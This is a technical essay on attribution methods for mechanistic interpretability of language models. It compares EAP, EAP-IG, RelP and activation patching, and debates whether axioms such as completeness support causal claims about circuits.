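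So an approximation of patching outperformed a search that used real patches. This can happen because recovering a circuit requires only that its edges rank above the others, regardless of the size of each score. Unlike EAP, ACDC also makes pruning decisions that depend on which edges it has already removed. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are imperfect. On the docstring task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone.

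*Have Faith in Faithfulness* used a test that needs no hand-made circuit. It scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small on six tasks and built circuits from up to 1,000 high-scoring edges, or up to 2,000 if a task needed more. It then gave every other edge its corrupted activation. Faithfulness is 1 if the metric keeps its clean value and 0 if it falls to its corrupted value.

| Task | Faithfulness of the circuits |
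|---|---|
| Names | Activation patching passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG stay near 0.6 |
| Gendered pronouns | Activation patching leads up to 500 edges; EAP and EAP-IG also pass 0.8 |
| Later year | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Country of a capital | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges |
| Category of a word | EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 1 at 2,000 edges; EAP gets halfway |

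EAP failed on subject-verb agreement partly because it gave too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. Without that edge, many heads in the circuits had no input. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two differed noticeably.

These gains are more likely to come from evaluating the gradient at more than one point than from the axioms of integrated gradients. EAP-IG does not satisfy completeness. Neither does a simpler score that averages only the clean and corrupted gradients, and it fell behind EAP-IG on just one of the six tasks. Using more than one point makes it harder to miss a saturated edge. The sensitivity axiom is meant to prevent such misses, but neither score is guaranteed to satisfy it.

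Even the exact effects of single patches did not always give the best circuit. On the word-category task, neither circuit built from these effects matched the best EAP-IG circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* warns that the EAP-IG circuit may have done better by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

EAP-IG predicts the effects of single patches better than EAP on some measures but not others. Its Pearson correlation with the patch effects was above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's was always lower. But its average error wasn't consistently smaller, and its rank correlation over all edges was worse. Most edges hardly matter, so the order of these unimportant edges largely determines that rank correlation. Among the top 50 or so edges, EAP-IG agreed with activation patching more often than EAP did, which is probably why its small circuits worked better.

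A circuit can also recover most of a known circuit's components without preserving the behaviour. For the name task, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the hand-made circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0. The corresponding circuit for the later-year task reached 51%.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, with 100 prompt pairs from the name task. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs one at a time, and measured the Pearson correlation between the effects of patching and each method's scores. RelP generally did better than attribution patching, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. The largest difference was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956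 for RelP.

One large error can bring the correlation near zero or below, even when the other estimates are accurate. If the true effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the estimates are 40, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is −0.75 although three of the four estimates are exact. Multiplying every score by ten would also leave the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether a method gets the sum right.

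Completeness cannot explain RelP's advantage, since RelP doesn't guarantee it when the baseline is a corrupted run. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If x is 1 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, the output falls by about 0.85. RelP holds the probability at its clean value of 0.84 and multiplies it by the distance of 4, which gives an estimated fall of about 3.4. Attribution patching gives 4.3. RelP is closer, but both estimates are far too high. RelP made the better predictions on this test even though it also violates slice invariance, the version of implementation invariance for components, which attribution patching satisfies.

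Arora and colleagues tested whether RelP also finds better circuits by using it in place of integrated gradients in their subject-verb agreement experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. RelP took one backward pass instead of ten and did better in almost every setting. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP reproduced the model's behaviour almost fully, and ablating them removed almost all of it. RelP gave no improvement for sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream.

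RelP also did better when Arora and colleagues used zero as the baseline for scoring. Their proof that RelP is complete applies in that case, so its advantage there is compatible with completeness. But RelP also did better with corrupted prompts, where the proof does not apply. In their smaller Pythia-70M experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the two methods produced about equally faithful circuits of autoencoder features.

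### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 so that researchers could compare methods on the same models and tasks. One part tests circuits made of attention heads, MLPs and the edges between them. It uses a method's attribution scores to build circuits of many sizes, replaces the activations outside each circuit with those from a contrasting prompt, and averages the distance between each circuit's faithfulness and 1. An average of 0 means the circuits match the full model at every size.

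Arora and colleagues added RelP to the published results for Llama 3.1. Their tasks were the name task, arithmetic, a set of multiple-choice questions, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of science exam questions:

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
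| EAP-IG, input path | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, activation path | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark, but on average it ties with plain EAP, which uses a single gradient and guarantees neither completeness nor sensitivity. The version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations did worst of the four, mainly because of the science questions. On the name task and arithmetic, all four methods score so close to 0 that the results barely distinguish them.

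The choice of unit mattered much more than the choice of score. Scoring whole components instead of edges raised the average from 0.08 to 0.45 with a single gradient, and from 0.10 to 0.41 with the input-path version of integrated gradients. Integrating the gradient helped slightly with components and hurt slightly with edges, so the benchmark does not support the general claim that a more elaborate path leads to better circuits.

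### Circuits that survive a change of wording

All of these tests use one set of prompts for scoring and similar prompts for evaluation. *Beyond Patching* cites earlier findings that the choice of corrupted prompt can change which circuit is found, and that circuits found with a fixed template may not carry over to paraphrases. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses no corrupted prompts. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, averages it over paraphrases of each prompt, and finds the few directions that explain most of the variation between prompts. An attention head or MLP matrix scores highly if its weights have a large share in those directions and the gradients in its layer agree with each other.

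The paper tests the rankings by corrupting the highest-ranked units together and measuring how fast the metric moves away from its clean value. It reports results comparable to or better than those of EAP and related methods on twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, all ten top-ranked heads belonged to the known circuit.

These scores are never negative and have no baseline, so they have no total effect to sum to. Their rankings can still be competitive with EAP's, which shows that a useful ranking does not require completeness, even as an approximate goal. The stability across wordings is harder to interpret because the method averages over paraphrases before scoring. Averaging attribution patching scores over the same paraphrases would also reduce their variation.

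### Changing one axiom at a time

A comparison tests an axiom only if the two methods differ in whether they satisfy that axiom and in nothing else that could affect the result. None of the comparisons above meets this condition. Replacing attribution patching with RelP gives up slice invariance, but it also changes how the method treats LayerNorm, attention and activation functions. EAP and EAP-IG differ in how much compute they use and where they measure the gradient, but neither satisfies completeness.

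An experiment on edges by Arora and colleagues comes closest. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and used RelP to score the connections between them in two ways. The direct scores counted only the direct effect of one neuron on another, including effects through attention but not through MLPs in between. The total scores also included the routes through those MLPs. With a zero baseline and every source included, the direct scores coming into a neuron sum to its activation, while the total scores count some of the same influence more than once. The direct scores gave better circuits than the total scores and also beat EAP-IG's form of integrated gradients. This fits the idea that avoiding double counting helps, but because the two scores measure different effects, it could equally mean that direct effects are the better guide to which edges to keep.

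A cleaner test would compare EAP-IG with conductance, which is complete on a cut and differs from EAP-IG only in how it weights the same gradients. Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients to internal components, and note that recent benchmarks leave it out. The comparison would need some care, because conductance can give a non-zero score to a component whose activation is the same in both runs, while EAP-IG cannot.

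Another test is to run RelP with and without the half rule in models with gated MLPs, where its completeness with a zero baseline depends on that rule. This would vary completeness while leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Dropping the rule would inflate the scores of early components relative to late ones, because early components' paths to the output pass through more gated MLPs. Both tests should compare the summed scores with the effects of jointly ablating sets of components of different sizes, because correlations and rankings don't detect errors of scale.

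## Which causal claims need which axioms

Researchers usually score components in order to support a causal claim, such as that head 9.9 has an effect, or that a set of heads is enough to produce the behaviour. Most such claims have an experiment that tests them directly:

| Claim | Intervention that tests it | Axiom needed |
|---|---|---|
| Head 9.9 has an effect | Noise or denoise the head alone | None |
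| The name movers are jointly necessary | Noise all of them together | None |
| A circuit is sufficient | Give everything outside it corrupted activations | None |
| Head 9.9 acts through head 10.7 | Patch only the connection between them | None |
| Head 9.9 accounts for 40% of the behaviour | Depends on the meaning of "accounts for" | Completeness, if all the shares must add up to 100% |

A causal claim needs no axioms if someone runs the experiment that tests it. Axioms matter when an attribution score replaces the experiment. Concluding from a score of zero that a head has no effect relies on sensitivity, which attribution patching violates. A non-zero score doesn't prove an effect either, because the dummy axiom allows a non-zero score even when the patch does nothing. Comparing a head's score between two models relies on slice invariance.

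Claims about sufficiency also need care, because two different experiments are called tests of sufficiency and they can give different results. In the chain of copying nodes, denoising the first node restores the output if the later nodes recompute, but restores nothing if the experimenter holds the later nodes at their corrupted values.

The claim that a head accounts for 40% of an effect has a weak and a strong reading. Suppose noising head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by 2.8, out of a total effect of 7. The weak reading is that removing the head removes 40% of the effect, and one patch is enough to test this. The strong reading is that the head accounts for 40% and everything else accounts for the remaining 60%. This doesn't follow from the weak reading, since in an AND gate, for example, removing either unit removes 100% of the effect. Only the strong reading needs scores that satisfy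 completeness on a cut.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, which Judea Pearl put into its modern form, supports claims about how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable, the mediator. Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020 with *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, where the mediators were neurons and attention heads.

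Let component c be the mediator, and take the corrupted run as the starting point. In patching notation, Pearl's definitions are

direct effect = m(x | c ← c(x′)) − m(x′)

indirect effect = m(x′ | c ← c(x)) − m(x′)

For the direct effect, the prompt changes from corrupted to clean but c stays at its corrupted value. For the indirect effect, only c changes, so this is the denoising effect of c. Now subtract the direct effect from the total effect, m(x) − m(x′). The m(x′) terms cancel, leaving m(x) − m(x | c ← c(x′)), which is the noising effect of c. Therefore

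total effect = direct effect + noising effect of c

always holds, but the direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if noising and denoising c give the same result.

Suppose the prompt supplies a value x that is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, c copies it, and the metric combines the two:

| Metric | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + c | 2 | 1 | 1 |
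| xc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x + c − xc | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, neither route has any effect without the other, while in the third, either route alone produces the full effect. Mediation studies often report the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. For the third metric, c mediates 100% of the effect, yet noising c changes nothing, so a calculation based on noising would give a proportion of 0%. Both numbers are correct results of real experiments, but they can't both be c's share of the effect.

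### Necessary sets, sufficient sets and gates

A similar asymmetry affects circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* works out the smallest set of edges that passes each of the two usual tests, faithfulness and completeness. A circuit is complete here if the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed. Both tests require every edge of the sums. Faithfulness also requires every edge of the AND gates but only one edge from each OR gate, while completeness requires every edge of the OR gates but only one from each AND gate.

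In the paper's toy example, A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. All four inputs are 1 in the clean run, so the output is 2.

| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

The first circuit is sufficient, but removing it leaves half the output. Removing the second circuit eliminates the output, but that circuit can't produce the full output by itself. Noising the inputs one at a time finds A₁ and A₂, while denoising finds A₃ and A₄, so finding all four requires both.

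*Rethinking Circuit Completeness* ran three search methods on GPT-2 Small with both noising and denoising, and compared the results with noising alone for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. On the name task with 1,000 edges, combining the two directions reduced the difference between circuits from two seeds by about 22 edges for ACDC and about 90 for EdgePruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. Faithfulness was about the same, which the paper acknowledges makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

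Noising and denoising together still don't guarantee a complete circuit. The analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. If the output is instead (a AND b) OR (c AND d), noising any one input doesn't change the output because the other pair still works, and denoising any one input doesn't change it because that input's partner is still corrupted. Patching single inputs in both directions therefore misses all four.

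A greedy search does better here because it leaves earlier patches in place. Going in alphabetical order, it keeps c and d under noising, and b and d under denoising. The combined circuit is b, c and d. This circuit can produce the output alone, and removing it eliminates the output. It therefore passes both tests in the table, even though it omits a, which the model uses. The stricter test that Wang and colleagues proposed would reveal the omission. It removes the same parts from the circuit and the model, then compares what is left. Without c, the circuit fails, but the model still works because it has a and b.

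None of this involves an attribution axiom. Noising scores satisfy sensitivity but still miss the OR gate, and a list of scores with the right sum could miss it too.

### The argument that the axioms don't matter

These cases suggest a general argument against relying on the axioms. The axioms constrain how a method divides credit, whereas a causal claim states the result of a specified intervention. Showing that a method satisfies the axioms therefore neither establishes nor refutes a causal claim.

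The first premise holds for the first four claims in the opening table. Even "the Shapley value of this head is 0.5" describes the result of an intervention, although a randomised one, because a Shapley value averages the results of many patches. The exception is the strong reading of the 40% claim, which is partly a causal claim and partly a choice about how to split interactions. No experiment can settle that choice.

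The second premise is true of symmetry but not of sensitivity, which concerns the result of a single patch. If a score is zero and the patch changes the metric, the score is wrong about that patch under any convention for assigning credit. Completeness falls in between. Complete scores correctly predict the result of one intervention, the total effect of noising a whole cut, but they do not determine how the members of the cut would behave separately.

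If we set sensitivity aside, the conclusion seems right. Shapley values satisfy completeness, but they are the same for AND and OR gates even though only the AND gate needs both units. Satisfying completeness therefore doesn't show that a unit is necessary. Activation patching violates completeness but still measures the effect of each patch exactly, so the violation doesn't refute those measurements.

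### What completeness is good for

Defenders of completeness can accept all this and reply that the axiom has other uses, such as normalisation. If the scores sum to a known quantity, a score of 0.3 is easier to interpret and to compare between prompts with different total effects.

Completeness also helps catch errors. If a method is complete in theory, any gap between the sum of its scores and the total effect must come from the computation. Suppose the metric equals y when y is above 1 and is 0 otherwise, and y is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The total effect is 2, but integrating the gradient gives only 1, however many steps one uses, because the gradient does not capture the metric's jump at y = 1. Comparing the sum with the total effect reveals the problem. Errors that cancel, such as 0.3 in one score and −0.3 in another, would still pass this check.

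Completeness shows how much a list of components leaves out. If the scores of twenty heads sum to 95% of the total effect, the scores of everything else on the cut must sum to the other 5%. Activation patching does not give this remainder.

If components interact only in pairs, the Shapley scores of the unlisted components sum to the average of two patch effects, one from noising them all together and one from denoising them all together. An interaction between a listed and an unlisted component counts fully in the noising effect, half in this sum, and not at all in the denoising effect. The remainder is therefore reliable if the listed and unlisted components barely interact. Otherwise, it is halfway between two effects that may differ.

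The co-ablation results of Gong and colleagues indicate the size of this problem. If we treat the three name movers as one player and the eight backups as another, their separate effects of 0.28 and 0.30 and joint effect of 1.30 give Shapley values of 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. A list with only the name movers would leave 0.66 of the joint effect unattributed. But removing the backups has an effect of 0.30 if the name movers are intact and 1.02 if they are not.

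When many components interact, the remainder (the share of attribution left off the list) can be useless for judging what the unlisted components do. In an AND gate with twenty units, each unit has a Shapley value of 5%, so a list of nineteen leaves out only 5%, but noising the missing unit destroys the behaviour. In an OR gate with twenty units, the Shapley values are the same, so a list of one leaves out 95%, but noising the other nineteen changes nothing. I think it is almost always better to noise all the unlisted components at once, which takes one forward pass per prompt.

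### The dispute over completeness

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for completeness using examples where a layer has a single unit, including the overshoot and wrong-sign examples from earlier. Because everything passes through that unit, its score should match the change in the output in both size and sign.

This is a good objection to gradient times activation and internal influence, but it doesn't support completeness in particular. When one unit forms the whole cut, its noising effect, its denoising effect and every complete score all equal the total effect. Activation patching therefore also passes the test, though it isn't complete. Single-unit layers can't show how to divide an effect between two units, which is the only case where completeness and patching differ.

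Leino and colleagues reply that they find the insistence on completeness "difficult to get behind". They distinguish attribution, the amount of a quantity that belongs to a neuron, from influence, the quantity's sensitivity to that neuron, and see no reason why sensitivities should add up to any particular total. They also point out that some respected measures in game theory are not complete. They cite Straffin's analysis of two indices of voting power, only one of which is complete. Which index is appropriate depends on how independent the voters are.

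The two indices are the Shapley value (in its voting form) and the Banzhaf index, and the comparison carries over neatly to patching. Give each of the other n − 1 components its clean activation with probability p, independently, and measure the average effect of switching component i from corrupted to clean. The chance that the clean ones are exactly the set S is

p^|S| (1 − p)^(n − 1 − |S|)

If each of the other components is clean with probability p, setting p to ½ gives the Banzhaf index. Drawing a single p for all components uniformly between 0 and 1 gives each set S of clean components an average chance of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, which is the Shapley weight. In the game where at least two of three units must be clean, the Banzhaf index gives each unit ½ and the Shapley value gives each ⅓, so only the Shapley values sum to the total effect of 1. But both are averages over experiments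 that anyone could run, and they differ only in that the Shapley value's shared p makes the other components tend to be clean or corrupted together. This supports Leino and colleagues, since completeness here is a by-product of one way of randomising.

Apollo Research included completeness among its axioms because it wanted to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact, and to use those strengths to find modules in a network. A commenter on the post argues that we neither need nor want completeness, that no sensible method can achieve it in interpretability or in attribution generally, and that the derivative at the baseline is of no interest. One of the researchers asks whether the commenter is equally sceptical of Shapley values. The researcher says completeness seems desirable because it keeps attributions "properly normalized", and that scores not bounded in some way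 hardly seem to be attributions.

Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so it doesn't bound each one. Suppose the metric is 0.01 sin(1000(a − b)), and both units are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. On the straight line between the two runs, a equals b, so the slope is 0.01 × 1000 = 10 with respect to a and −10 with respect to b. Integrated gradients therefore gives a score of 10 to a and −10 to b, which sum to the total effect of 0. Activation patching can't give either unit a score above 0.01 in magnitude, because the metric always stays between −0.01 and 0.01 and is 0 in both runs. Real networks are smoother than this, but the example shows that patching can keep scores within a sensible range without relying on completeness.

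The commenter also asks whether integrated gradients is just slower than ablation. The researchers answer that for all pairs of features in two layers of d features each, ablation takes d² forward passes, while integrated gradients takes a number of backward passes proportional to d. This is right for measuring how each connection affects the final loss. But the post's stated aim is to attribute the activations of one layer to those of an earlier one, and d ablations are enough for that, because each ablation shows the change in every feature of the later layer at once.

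*Feature Attribution from First Principles* also considers completeness and the dummy axiom too restrictive, and keeps only linearity. It proves that any method satisfying all three axioms gives the same scores as the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus an attribution of whatever the linear approximation misses. So if the part of the network above a cut is nearly linear, these methods give nearly the same scores, provided the extra term is small. The paper bounds that term by assuming that a small change in the model's outputs causes only a small change in the scores. Integrated gradients violates this assumption, as the sine example shows, but its extra term can still be bounded if the model's curvature is limited.

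### An impossibility theorem for complete methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness can make attribution scores uninformative. They consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves when one feature changes slightly from its actual value, for example whether the output rises or falls. The user sees only the attributions and can apply any decision rule to them, including a randomized one.

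A rule for deciding between the two possibilities, "rising" and "falling", has one worst-case chance of being right over all rising models and another over all falling models. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, these two chances sum to at most 1, which is the sum a coin toss achieves. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than before. It means that if the model is a sum of single-variable functions, each variable gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

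The theorem also assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It further assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

The proof uses models that depend on a single feature j. For these models, completeness and linearity fix the feature's score at f(xⱼ) minus the average of f over the baseline. Changing f far from xⱼ can alter that average while leaving f the same near xⱼ. One can therefore take a model that rises near xⱼ and another that falls there, and give both any score by adjusting them only far from xⱼ.

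The same construction works for a hidden unit. Let c be 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let it be the only member of the cut:

| Metric | Complete score | Noising effect | Slope at c = 2 | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c/2 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| min(c, 3 − c) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

A small increase in c raises the first metric and lowers the second, but any complete method gives the unit a score of 1 for both. Attribution patching uses the slope, so it gets the direction of the small change right, but it gets the sign of the full patch's effect on the second metric wrong.

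Applied to a hidden layer, then, the result limits what complete scores can reveal about small changes to an activation, such as whether amplifying a head a little would help the model. The result doesn't extend to full patches, because a patch moves the component to its corrupted value, which is the baseline and lies outside the neighbourhood. In the models that the proof uses, the complete score for a single corrupted run equals the patch effect. The two can differ only when components interact, as in the gates.

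The richness condition may also fail inside a network. If only a linear map separates the layer from the metric, complete and linear scores correctly predict the effects of both small changes and full patches. The theorem also limits only what a user can infer from scores alone, so it doesn't constrain someone who has the network and can run the experiment. For inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can outperform more complex attribution methods.

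A worst-case result might have little bearing on ordinary models, so the paper also considers an average over models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. It states that a complete score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of these models. The only condition given, that xⁿ averages between ½ and 1 over the baseline, isn't enough to guarantee this. With n = 2 and a single baseline point at 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of models. The result holds if the baseline values of x also average to zero.

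The experiments are better evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved individual features by up to a tenth of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, were little better than guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

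### States that no prompt produces

Running the intervention avoids these problems of inference, but if the patch creates a state that no prompt produces, its effect may have little to do with how the model normally works.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a case that involves patching a single direction in an activation, which replaces only the part of the activation that lies along that direction. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, d and s. The value of d differs between the clean and corrupted runs, but nothing downstream uses it. The value of s affects the output, but it is 0 on every prompt. The information the model uses, r, reaches the output by another route, and the metric is r + 2s. In the clean run, r = 1 and (d, s) = (1, 0). In the corrupted run, all three are 0, so the total effect is 1.

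Suppose we now noise the direction halfway between d and s. The clean and corrupted activations differ by (1, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (½, ½). Subtracting it from the clean activation leaves (½, −½). The metric falls from 1 to 1 + 2 × (−½) = 0, so the patch removes the whole effect. It does this by activating s, a dormant part of the network that is 0 in both runs. Patching the entire layer leaves s at 0 and so changes nothing. A researcher who saw only the result of the diagonal patch could easily conclude, wrongly, that this direction carries the information.

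The axioms don't help here. Because the metric is linear, activation patching, attribution patching, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all assign 1 to the diagonal direction, −1 to the direction at right angles to it, and 1 to r. These scores sum to the total effect of 1. Describing the same layer by d and s gives each a score of 0, and these scores also satisfy every axiom but are not misleading.

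Leino and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of problem with distributional marginality, which makes influence depend only on derivatives at real inputs. But in this example the derivative with respect to s is 2 on every real prompt, even though s never changes. A derivative compares a real activation with nearby ones, which may never occur. Multiplying the derivative by the difference between the runs corrects the score for s but not for the diagonal.

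Makelov and colleagues reported examples of illusions in GPT-2 Small's name task and in factual recall. They also presented a direction in the name task that they considered genuine, citing earlier work on the circuit as evidence. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes some intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argued that the examples found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

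The reply's objection to the definition is reasonable. A direction isn't necessarily an illusion just because patching the whole layer has no effect. For example, a layer could hold two numbers that both change with the prompt and push the metric in opposite directions by the same amount. Patching the whole layer would then do nothing, although the model uses both numbers every time. A better test is whether the patched activation stays within the range that real prompts produce, in every direction that later layers read. In the toy example it doesn't, because patching moves s to −½.

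Whether this matters depends on the claim. In the toy example, changing this direction can change the answer, which may be all that someone who wants to edit the model needs. But the model does not use this direction to do the task, even though the patch that seems to show that it does is accurate, repeatable and consistent with every axiom.
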